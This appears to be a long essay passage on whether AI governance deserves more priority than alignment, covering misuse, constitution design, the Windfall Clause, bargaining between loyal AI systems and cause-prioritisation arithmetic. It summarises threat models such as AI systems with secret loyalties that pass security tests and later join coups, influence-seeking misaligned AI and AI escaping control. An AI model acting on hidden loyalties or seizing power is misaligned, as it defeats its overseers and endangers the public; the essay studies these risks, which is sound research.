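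In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a governance question: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. He rejects the idea that a system can be aligned in the abstract. The published method aligns the system for its operator, and most of the remaining problems follow from that.

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later worked on AI risk, listed several issues besides misalignment: imbalances of power, the uses people find for early AI, new forms of intelligent life, policies that persist through rapid change, and the speed of change itself. He looked for issues where good or bad handling could make the future durably and dramatically different. He based this filter on a view he disagreed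 with, that AI will only bring the same future sooner, which would leave nothing special to prepare for. He still gave misalignment the most attention, because the other issues would hardly matter if AI had already defeated humanity.

### Reliable tools for criminals

A published alignment method would help criminals as much as anyone else. In their 2018 report on malicious use, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general more effective and harder to trace. They considered attacks on computers, physical attacks, and political ones such as propaganda and surveillance.

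One of their examples is spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written for a particular victim. A fraudster who needs half an hour for each message can send sixteen in a working day. If one in a hundred succeeds, the fraudster finds less than one victim a week. Software that writes 100,000 equally good messages a day would find a thousand victims a day. As with the ransom software, reliability makes the software more dangerous.

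A company can still have its own system refuse to help a fraudster, but the alignment method also works on a system that he trains himself or copies from somebody else. Karnofsky mentions Bostrom's worry that home biology tools might one day let anyone with basic training kill millions of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a nonprofit that studies the worst outcomes AI could have, singles out biological weapons and cyberattacks in its overview of near-term dangers.

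A system with the wider kind of alignment would refuse to help with any of this. That protects people only if criminals can't get a system with the narrower kind, which they would have good reason to want. Somebody would therefore have to control who can train or run powerful systems, so misuse remains a governance problem under both definitions. A drawback of such controls is that they leave AI in the hands of a few people.

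### Who gives the orders

Dafoe's 2020 essay says that a developer who has just built a safe superintelligence must decide how to set up lasting control over it and how to share what it produces. Dafoe called this problem "constitution design" because the solution would amount to a constitution over the superintelligence. He gave it only one sentence, but it is probably the clearest example of a problem that a working alignment technique would not solve.

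Suppose an AI system obeys any five of its developer's nine board members. Those five can then ask it how to persuade or replace the other four. Requiring all nine to agree would protect the minority, but any one member could then block the response to an emergency. The designers must also decide who replaces a member who dies, who may change the rules, and whether the system should obey a court that orders the board to stop. Intent alignment doesn't help with these questions, because it assumes someone has already decided whose wishes the system should follow.

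*The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), a list that Wei Dai started and Daniel Kokotajlo later maintained, includes the risk that a small religious or ideological group controls the AI systems and imposes its values on everyone. William Saunders, who suggested this item, pointed out that technical design could affect its likelihood. It matters when in development the builders load values into a system and how many people's values they load, so constitution design is partly an engineering task.

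Karnofsky wrote that such control could quickly become worldwide. If AI can do hundreds of years of scientific work in a few months, a country that gets it a few months early may be centuries ahead in technology. He suggested that evenly matched rivals might agree in advance to share resources and territory, though he didn't know whether anyone could enforce such a deal. He also thought that people overrate the question of who wins, because they enjoy the idea of good guys beating bad guys and are too sure which side is which.

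Would-be dictators need other people's help, and Dafoe warned in his 2018 agenda that autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) develops this concern by describing three ways to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep to themselves the best systems for hacking, persuasion and strategy until nobody could stop them.

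Alignment makes all three routes easier, as it does with obedient weapons, so here progress on alignment adds to the work of governance. Davidson and his co-authors proposed rules on how AI projects may use their own systems, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several independent parties. The audits would need technical research, since a secretly loyal system would behave like the pretender in the hospital example, except that someone would have designed it to pretend.

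Under the wider definition, an aligned system would refuse to take part in a coup. But people disagree about what is good for everyone, so the builders need a fair way to settle the disagreement. The developer also has to choose to build such a system even when one that met only the narrower definition would give the developer more power.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which Dafoe co-wrote, is a fairly detailed proposal for the second half of Dafoe's problem, sharing the gains. It proposes that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large profits they might later earn, meaning profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the AI that produced it, such as lost jobs.

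The donation would work like an income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. The bands are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so inflation and ordinary growth wouldn't trigger a donation.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
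| 10% to 100% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

That comes to about $49 per person per year if shared equally among ten billion people. It could pay for a lot of retraining but not replace anyone's wages. The sums become large only when a single company dominates the world economy. If a company earned half of world output, it would owe about $58 trillion, or roughly $5,800 per person.

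O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign the Clause early because the promise is cheap while success is unlikely. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of reaching $5 trillion by 2060 and then owing the same donation every year forever. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, though their stated inputs give about $980 million if payments start in 2061. The promise looks cheap on either calculation, because these figures cover all future years, while Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million in that year alone.

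The Clause becomes more expensive to sign as the windfall gets closer. Five years before the windfall, with an even chance of success, the same formula puts the expected cost at about $1.5 trillion. Companies that now think they are close to transformative AI would therefore find the Clause much harder to sign than a company in 2019 would have.

The low initial cost also matters legally. American courts judge a corporate gift by whether it was reasonable when the managers made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That sum would have been absurd pay for a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

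Some people would rather have governments tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that the Clause needs only the agreement of individual companies, whereas a large tax reform needs a political majority, and that most taxes stay within one country. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the Clause as a middle way for this reason. It also leaves open how to compensate the people whose work trained a model while the model keeps earning money.

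Enforcement is the bigger weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that careful drafting would close most loopholes, but conceded that the Clause alone probably couldn't stop a company that deliberately broke its word. A company with a tenth of the world's income would also be unusually hard to sue, and its aligned systems would help it pay or avoid paying, whichever it chose. A system aligned under the wider definition would refuse to cheat and might favour sharing, but it would still need some account of fair shares, and decent people disagree about what is fair.

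### When each side's system is loyal

The conflicts that Hammond and colleagues described, between systems aligned with different users, would also remain. Jesse Clifton, one of their co-authors, had already focused on such conflicts in his 2019 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. In the agenda's preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it is most concerned with "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, and that threats between powerful AI systems may be among the largest sources of such suffering. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges argued that successful alignment doesn't sufficiently address the risk that bargaining fails catastrophically.

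Suppose two countries each want a territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 20, and the winner would take all of the territory. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 50 minus 20, or 30, from fighting. Many divisions of the territory would give both sides more than 30, and both would be better off with any of these than with war.

Now suppose that each side privately believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Each expects 80 minus 20, or 60, from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. They go to war even though it leaves both worse off on average, and perfectly aligned military systems would fight it for them.

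Aligned systems could prevent some wars in which both sides expect to win. A system that tries to serve its government should tell it the truth about its chances, and accurate estimates can't give both sides an 80 percent chance of winning. But a country may be confident because it has a secret weapon that would be useless if its rival knew about it, so its system couldn't share the reasons for its estimate with the rival.

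Commitment causes a different difficulty. AI systems may be able to make promises that people can't, for instance by letting others inspect the instructions that bind them. A system could then promise to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same promise, which would let suspicious rivals trust each other. But as *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) points out, the same ability lets both sides lock in conflicting demands. If each country's system irrevocably promises to accept no less than 65 of the 100, the countries will fight even if both know all the facts.

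Clifton's agenda also discusses "surrogate goals" as a defence against threats. Suppose a system protects a hospital, and its designers have it act as though it cared just as much about a worthless statue. A blackmailer who would have threatened the hospital may now threaten the statue. If the system refuses to give in and he carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt. This works only if he finds the statue as good a target as the hospital, and if the system doesn't give in more often than before, since that would attract more blackmailers.

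Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the agenda made sense for people who consider preventing extreme suffering far more important than preventing extinction. Otherwise he expected other safety research to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed both more likely and easier to address technically. This objection is reasonable today, but it doesn't apply in the thought experiment, where the published method has already dealt with the uncaring AI.

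If every system had the wider kind of alignment, most of these conflicts would disappear, though systems might still disagree about the facts or about what is good. A mixture of the two kinds could be more dangerous, because a threat to make people suffer works only on a system that cares about them, which makes a benevolent system a better target for blackmail than a selfish one.

### When people want the wrong thing

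The published method gives people what they want, which is good only if they want good things and keep wanting them. In late 2018 Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for years, argued that people have safety problems much like those of machine learning systems. An image classifier can work well on photographs like those it was trained on but fail on unfamiliar ones. A few carefully chosen changes to a picture can also make the classifier mislabel it. Dai suspected that human values are similar, leading to sensible choices in a small range of familiar situations and bad ones almost everywhere else.

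An aligned system could take people outside that range without any bad intention. It could give them power faster than their moral judgement develops, or invent entertainments they can't resist. If a user asks for the best argument about a moral question, it may search through millions and return one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

People with different aims would also use their systems to change each other's minds. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because a manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the victim now agrees. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference precisely enough to train a system on it. Karnofsky included early applications in his list because of a related concern. He hoped people would use the first powerful systems more for education and finding the truth than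 for persuasion.

To show how unreliable moral instincts might become, Dai imagined a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved apparently conscious creatures. May the player switch the game off? Does saving it first make a difference if the player never means to load it again? What if an identical copy is running somewhere else? Leaving the game running could also be a mistake, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

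Karnofsky raised similar puzzles about politics. If a digital person has a vote, and someone can copy that person a billion times, a country must restrict copying, restrict voting or find some other answer. Someone could also design billions of digital people who all support the same ideology. He thought early decisions on such matters could last, so it might be important to agree on principles before there are many digital people.

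Shah wasn't convinced that the comparison with machine learning holds, because people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is unfamiliar and distrust their first reaction. Shah added that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai answered that reasoning and intuition can fail together, as in Nazism and cults. Another commenter thought reasoning was the more dangerous of the two, because a grand theory may recommend killing a class of people and a gut feeling that this is wrong may prevent it.

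Christiano accepted the basic claim and disagreed mostly about how important and tractable the problem was compared with intent alignment. He suggested research on how people deliberate well and AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want. He also suggested changing institutions to reduce the pressure on people's values, which is the only one of the three that counts as governance in the ordinary sense.

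Whether this problem remains under the wider definition depends on what the system takes to be good. Dai used "alignment" broadly enough to include what people really should value, so for him the problem was part of alignment. If the system simply follows society's present values, the problem remains. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* makes this argument about suffering, warning that alignment with current values could preserve their blind spots and even make them permanent.

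### Could aligned systems solve the rest?

The published method would give people facing these problems AI advisers that are trying to help and may be cleverer than any human expert. Shah thought researchers who improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, could leave problems like Dai's to the future. Christiano also expected AI systems to eventually do much more of this work than people, but he added that a lot of damage could happen before then.

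The best reason to think that alignment deserves a special place on the list is that aligned systems could help with almost everything else, whereas a solution to misuse does little to help with alignment. Aligned systems could find the flaws in a proposed constitution before anyone adopts it, or check whether a rival is keeping to a treaty. Some of this help could come before superintelligence. *Our research*, the catalogue of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for transformative AI, argues for speeding up the development of tools that improve people's judgement or help groups with different aims work together. Its suggestions include investing in the right data and making the tools easier to adopt. Background progress in AI limits how much these efforts can achieve, but even a small speedup could be decisive.

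How much help people get from aligned AI depends first on whom it serves. A president can ask a loyal AI adviser how to hand over power fairly or how to avoid ever handing it over, and the adviser will work equally hard on either request. The people with the best systems mostly want to solve the problems of misuse and accidents, but they may themselves be the obstacle to good constitution design.

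Institutions may also adapt too slowly. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per distance travelled took fifty years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, as institutions learned from one crash after another, and they may not have that long with AI. Aligned systems could draft a law in minutes, but a parliament that passes it an hour later hasn't had time to find out what voters think of it. Karnofsky therefore considered whether slowing the technology itself would be better.

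Finally, some choices can't be undone. Karnofsky observed that digital people need not age or die, and that whoever sets up their virtual world could program it to reset whenever a different party or religion gained ground. The early choice is important because either a bad government or good protections for rights could then last indefinitely.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought used these limits to argue that alignment isn't enough. They expected AI to compress a century of technological progress into a few years and to bring "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship, a rush for resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They accepted that people can leave some of these to later AI systems, but argued that others will arrive before the systems that could help, or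 involve decisions that close off later options.

One way to sort the remaining problems, following their argument, is by whether they can wait for better AI. Curing a disease can wait, since the disease will still be there, almost everyone wants the cure, and a failed treatment doesn't rule out the next one. Rules for who controls the first superintelligence can't wait, because somebody will control it from the first day and may be able to keep that control. The Windfall Clause can't wait long either, since it becomes more expensive for firms to sign as the windfall gets closer.

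But even when a problem can't wait, people may not be able to do useful work on it today. Karnofsky was doubtful about introducing a universal basic income now in case AI causes lasting unemployment, because he saw no clear reason why this would be politically easier before the unemployment than during it. Dafoe thought that any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail, but he still valued the planning because it trains people who can adapt when the time comes. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that neither man could have known.

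### How researchers divided the risk

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers how likely they thought each of several disasters was. They invited 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then say which scenario was responsible:

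- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
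- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.
- Something else happens.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "something else" it was 20 percent. Medians needn't add up to 100. Misalignment is the cause in the first three scenarios, and the median answer for those three combined was 50 percent. The typical respondent therefore attributed about half of the existential risk from AI to the other two scenarios or to something the survey hadn't named.

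Respondents disagreed a lot, which the average doesn't show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. For the hostile superintelligence, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5 percent and a quarter were at or above 20 percent. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for that scenario since entering the field. Respondents' confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and his co-authors advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios weren't cleanly separate.

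The survey didn't ask how likely each scenario would be if alignment were solved, so it doesn't directly answer the thought experiment. If AI had a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and half of that came from misalignment, the published method would seem to reduce the total to 5 percent. The real figure could be lower, because aligned systems might help prevent wars and misuse, and because some of the unnamed scenarios may involve misalignment too. It could also be higher, because reliable AI is more useful to a dictator or a terrorist, and because a world that avoids an early takeover by machines has more time for some other disaster to happen.

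## Whether the broader problem deserves more priority

In the 2020 survey of researchers, the typical respondent attributed about half of the existential risk from AI to something other than misalignment. If that is right, making AI go well is roughly twice as big a problem as alignment. But even if governance matters more because it includes alignment, that does not by itself mean the next researcher or dollar should go to governance.

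A whole problem is at least as important as any part of it, because solving the whole includes solving the part. But it doesn't follow that the next dollar should go to the whole problem. That depends on marginal value, the good that one more unit of money or work would do, which can be low even for a large problem.

The argument also relies on both the broad and the narrow sense of "governance". In the broad sense, a donor who pays for alignment research is already paying for governance, so the advice rules nothing out. The advice rules something out only if "governance" is used in the narrow sense, which doesn't include alignment research.

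Dafoe didn't argue this way. In the preface to his 2018 agenda, he told readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritise. He thought the research community had a vast range of work to do, and that people should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight. He called the possibilities of advanced AI "strikingly neglected" and saw a high-leverage opportunity in them. He reasoned that much of the harm and benefit would fall on other countries and later generations, so few people have an incentive to prepare. This argument about neglect would apply equally to a narrow problem.

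### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders and career advisers often estimate marginal value by breaking it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version with exact definitions, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers, and it took the original framework from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.) In this version:

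- Importance is the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the resources. It is high when few people are spending anything.

Multiplying them cancels the percentages:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

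All three factors depend on how broadly someone defines the problem. Suppose that making AI go well is worth 1,000 units of good, and alignment accounts for 400 of them. The world spends $200 million a year on the whole problem, including $50 million on alignment. A donor can give $1 million to an alignment project that would do 2 units of good, or spread the money across the whole problem in proportion to current spending. Assume that $1 million spent on everything except alignment does 0.4 units of good.

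| | Alignment project, scored under "alignment" | Same project, scored under "making AI go well" | $1 million spread over "making AI go well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| % more resources from $1 million | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good done by $1 million | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

In the first two columns, the wider boundary changes every factor, but the project does the same amount of good. In the last column, the donor supports the bigger problem and achieves less than half as much.

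Suppose instead that $1 million spent on the non-alignment work did 4 units of good. Spreading the money would then do 3.5 units, more than the alignment project, but the donor would do even more good by funding only the non-alignment work. Money spread over a field does an average of the good it would do in each part, so it can't do more good than money spent on the best part.

80,000 Hours warns about this effect. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising health problem to work on, and a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. So if breadth has any regular effect on these scores, it tends to lower them. This doesn't show that alignment deserves more priority, since an equally narrow piece of governance, such as checking whether a country is hiding a large stock of AI chips, might score higher.

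A worse mistake is to draw one boundary for importance and another for neglectedness. Dafoe's definition of the governance problem makes this easy because its aim is broad and its means are narrow. An enthusiast might count all 1,000 units under importance but, under neglectedness, only the $10 million that goes to people who call themselves governance researchers. If the other figures in the last column stay the same, the estimate rises from 0.8 to 16 units. 80,000 Hours therefore tells readers to assess importance and neglectedness together.

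Deciding whose work counts can also be hard. Most progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research by people who are not trying to stop ageing. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of neglectedness and allows for it under tractability, since extra money achieves less where others have already tried the promising ideas. Alignment and governance both have a lot of indirect work. OpenAI had commercial reasons to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and courts and competition authorities governed companies long before anyone wrote about AI governance.

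Even a careful score may not be precise enough to decide between the two fields. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the value. This suits comparisons between problems that differ greatly, such as global health, which gets about $300 billion of spending a year, and factory farming, which gets less than $100 million. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and considers a difference of three points or fewer a close call. A problem that is twice as important gets only about 0.6 extra points, and the twentyfold error in the example adds 2.6, which is still within the range of a close call.

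Critics of the framework illustrate the boundary problem with an extreme case. Suppose helping any poor person is equally cost-effective, and someone declares that helping one particular woman, who receives no aid, is a separate cause. Nobody spends anything on this cause, so its ratio of importance to spending is infinite, yet helping her does no more good than helping her neighbour. Defenders reply that this is an edge case and that comparing malaria with diabetes still makes sense. That seems fair where everyone agrees on the boundaries between causes, but one of the disagreements about alignment and governance is where to draw the boundary.

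Another criticism is that nobody can estimate tractability without a particular project in mind. On this view, "governance is a higher priority than alignment" means that the best governance projects anyone has thought of do more good per dollar than the best alignment projects. People can sometimes dismiss a whole problem without looking at projects, because it is tiny, because nothing would solve it, or because others will solve it anyway. Few people in this debate would say any of these things about either field. A funder who dismisses a field on a rough score also has little reason to look there again, and so may never find a good project that the first search missed.

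### When success requires both, and when either is enough

The scores treat each problem separately, but the value of progress in alignment depends on what happens in governance. As an invented example, suppose that alignment research will succeed with probability a = 0.5 and that governance, meaning policy and institutions, will succeed with probability g = 0.8. Suppose also that the two successes are statistically independent.

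| | A good outcome requires both | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | a × g | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − g) |
| Chance of a good outcome | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| After adding 0.05 to a | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| After adding 0.05 to g | 0.425 | 0.925 |

Improving alignment helps more if a good outcome requires both alignment and governance to succeed, while improving governance helps more if either is enough. One could describe alignment as part of governance, in the broad sense, in both cases, so that description doesn't show which improvement helps more.

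The reversal occurs because the same 0.05 is a different proportion of each probability. When both alignment and governance have to succeed, an extra 0.05 raises alignment's 0.5 chance of success by a tenth and governance's 0.8 chance by only a sixteenth, so improving the weaker field helps more. When either is enough, the outcome depends on the chance that both fail. The same 0.05 cuts governance's 0.2 chance of failure by a quarter and alignment's 0.5 chance by only a tenth, so improving governance helps more.

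In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to extinction risks in general, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics. A disaster causes extinction only if three layers of defence fail, meaning that people don't prevent it, don't stop it from becoming global, and don't survive and recover. Since the chance of extinction is the product of the three chances of failure, halving any one of them halves the total. They therefore recommend looking for the chance that people can reduce by the largest proportion, rather than by the most percentage points. In the example where success in either field is enough, reducing alignment's chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.25 does as much good as reducing governance's from 0.2 to 0.1.

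Which column is closer to reality depends on matters that neither field controls alone. For governance to be enough, a ban on dangerous systems would have to hold until somebody could align them. For alignment to be enough, people would need something like Dafoe's "technical miracle", and the remaining problems would have to be survivable. (If the right institutions were both necessary and sufficient, as Dafoe suggested in 2018, the chance of a good outcome would simply be g.)

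A donor who can't decide between the columns can average them. Adding 0.05 to g gains 0.025 in each column, because a is 0.5. Adding 0.05 to a gains 0.04 in the "both" column and 0.01 in the "either" column, which also averages 0.025 if the two are equally likely. With these figures, a donor should prefer alignment only if "both" seems more likely than "either".

This assumes that the two improvements cost the same, and they may not. Even when a good outcome requires both, spending on governance gains more per dollar if adding 0.05 to g costs less than five-eighths as much as adding 0.05 to a.

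### What the independence assumption hides

In practice, alignment and governance would probably succeed for some of the same reasons. A slow, friendly race would give engineers time and make treaties easier, whereas a fast, hostile one would damage both efforts. If alignment succeeds only in worlds where governance also succeeds, the chance that both succeed rises from 0.40 to 0.50, while the chance that at least one does falls from 0.90 to 0.80. This widens the gaps in the original rankings. Where both are necessary, extra work on alignment adds the full 0.05 and extra work on governance adds nothing, because governance already succeeds wherever alignment does. Where either is enough, the reverse is true.

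Success in governance or alignment may also help cause success in the other. Suppose that alignment has a 60 percent chance of success if governance succeeds, because developers then have time, and only a 10 percent chance if governance fails. The overall chance of alignment is still 0.5, and the chance that both succeed is 0.48. Adding 0.05 to g raises this to 0.51, while adding 0.05 to alignment's chance in both situations raises it to 0.52. Improving alignment's chance still helps more, but by a smaller margin than before, because improving governance now also makes alignment more likely.

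This is a better argument for prioritizing governance than the argument from breadth. If incentives determine how much companies spend on alignment, changing them could move far more money than a donor has. For example, a $1 million campaign with a 10 percent chance of getting a government to spend another $20 million on alignment research would add $2 million of research spending on average. The argument depends on the campaign's chance of success and on the government spending the money well, but not on whether alignment is considered part of governance.

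The influence can also be harmful. A technique that works only on today's systems, or that only makes them look safe, may lead regulators to relax. Suppose that a research programme raises a by 0.05, to 0.55, but lowers g by 0.03, to 0.77. If a good outcome requires both alignment and governance to succeed, its chance is 0.4235, slightly less than if the money had gone to governance. A treaty that locks in weak safety standards could harm alignment in a similar way.

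The formulas also treat success as all or nothing. A half-effective technique combined with a half-effective regulator might be enough, or might fail in a way that neither would alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their own calculation similarly leaves out interactions between the layers of defence. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the spread of the disease but also slow the research that would make it less deadly.

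### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe made a version of this point in his 2020 essay, where he wrote that work on managing competition and work on AI safety are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They can be complements, for example, if a better understanding of the dangers of competition helps safety researchers choose what to work on.

Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the extra unit less valuable. One column of the table is a pure case of complements and the other of substitutes. Suppose g rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If a good outcome requires both, the value of adding 0.05 to a rises from 0.04 to 0.045, so they are complements. If either is enough, that value falls from 0.01 to 0.005, so they are substitutes.

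A donor therefore needs to know what other donors are funding. If governance and alignment are complements, new money for governance is a reason to put more into alignment as well. If they are substitutes, it is a reason to put less into alignment, and a community that splits its efforts evenly may be wasting some of that effort.

Dafoe concluded that people must work on all promising strands and that the fields should stay in conversation. Conversation seems right whether or not the fields are substitutes, since researchers who never talk can't find out which is true. It is less clear that people must work on all strands. If the fields are substitutes, concentrating on one could be better until its easiest work runs out. The usual reason to spread resources is that early work in a field takes the best opportunities and leaves less valuable ones for later.

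Real alignment projects can both substitute for regulation and complement it. A cheaper alignment technique reduces the need for strict regulation, because developers need less pressure to use it. A tool that lets outsiders confirm that a developer has used the technique complements regulation, because nobody has to submit to the check unless a rule requires it. The same laboratory could produce both, and a donor choosing between "alignment" and "governance" would put them in the same category.

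### Three pictures of advanced AI

The 2020 essay also traces disagreements about priorities to different pictures of what advanced AI will be like. In the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is one or a few AI agents with abilities vastly superior to people's. Dafoe thought this picture most illuminating if AI improves very quickly. The more someone believes it, the more sense it makes to focus on cutting-edge AI and the few groups most likely to build such an agent, and to help those groups have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise.

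On the ecology perspective, the world contains many different AI systems, some of which may resemble agents and others services or corporations. The researcher Eric Drexler, for example, expected many narrow services, each superhuman at its own task, and thought they would be easier to build safely than one general agent. Safety work still matters on this perspective, but presumably more of it would address how systems affect one another.

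On the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity. Even mundane systems could weaken workers' bargaining power, make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets and upset the balance between nuclear powers. Dafoe considered this perspective the closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts. Someone who holds it would want experts in competition law, labour and arms control who also understand the technology.

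Dafoe's advice was much the same under the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives. Under both, existing social systems are more likely to shape the outcome, and the danger and the opportunities to reduce it are spread over more scenarios. The perspectives are compatible, since someone who worries mainly about superintelligence may still need to understand the economy and the rivalries in which it would appear.

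But where the next dollar should go depends on how much good it would do under each perspective, as well as how likely each perspective is. Suppose that $1 million for safety at the leading laboratories does 10 units of good if the superintelligence picture is right and 1 unit if it is wrong. The same sum for broader policy work does 2 units if that picture is right and 4 if it is wrong. A donor who gives the superintelligence picture only a 30 percent chance can expect 3.7 units from the laboratories and 3.4 from the policy work. Funding the laboratories is therefore the better choice, even though the donor thinks the superintelligence picture is probably wrong. If the donor gave that picture less than about a 27 percent chance, the policy work would be the better choice.

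Risk spread across many scenarios may be harder to reduce, because each project addresses only a small part of it. But a project that improves several scenarios at once would do a lot of good for the effort, which is why Dafoe drew attention to risk factors.

### Smoking and chemotherapy

An existential risk factor makes the destruction of humanity's future more likely but would not cause it by itself. Dafoe's examples include inequality, war between great powers and a decline in democracies' ability to reason together. He argued that a risk factor can deserve as much attention as a more direct cause, and compared this to cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investments in chemotherapy.

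The comparison shows that being far from the harm doesn't make a measure less valuable. A tobacco tax can prevent many people from developing tumours, even though it doesn't cure any. It also prevents deaths from heart disease, just as better relations between great powers could reduce the danger from misaligned AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

However, chemotherapy is a treatment, while alignment research is mostly preventive. It is most like looking for a way to make cigarettes harmless, which might well be worth more than a campaign against smoking if anyone knew how to do it. Chemotherapy is more like an emergency plan for shutting down an AI system that has already escaped control.

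The evidence is also weaker than it is for smoking. Doctors have followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers and know roughly how much smoking adds to the risk of lung cancer. No similar study can test whether inequality makes a civilisation more likely to lose control of its AI, because there is only one civilisation to observe. The effect of inequality on existential risk could be large or close to nothing. For some other social problems, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. For example, a government that is bad at regulating AI may also be bad at building dangerous AI.

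How the two kinds of work compare depends on how much each reduces the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent from misalignment, 3 percent from war and 2 percent from misuse. A diplomatic effort that reduces each of these by a tenth removes 1 percentage point in total. An alignment project that affects only the risk from misalignment has to cut that risk by more than a fifth to do better.

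Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take risk factors seriously, but they left open whether reducing particular risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors does the most good on the margin. They describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion prevented the airport from keeping taxiing planes off the runway. The attack was a risk factor because it removed a safeguard without directly causing the crash. But another safeguard on the ground might still have prevented the collision, and airports can probably add safeguards more easily than they can end terrorism.

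Dafoe said only that smoking policy *can* do more good than chemotherapy, which is true. That is a reason to look for risk factors that are easy to change. It doesn't show that governance work is usually better than alignment work, and it has little to do with whether alignment is part of governance, since anti-smoking policy doesn't include chemotherapy.

### When breadth does matter

A problem's breadth can affect the marginal value of working on it when one piece of work serves several problems. An expert on the computer chip industry might learn the subject once and then advise on export controls, monopolies and the inspection of data centres. Dafoe thought policy areas such as competition law and rivalry between great powers were already shaping each other, so the people working on them needed to be in one community. But as the exchange with Pongo showed, expertise doesn't transfer everywhere,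 and a broad label can make two subjects seem more closely related than they are.

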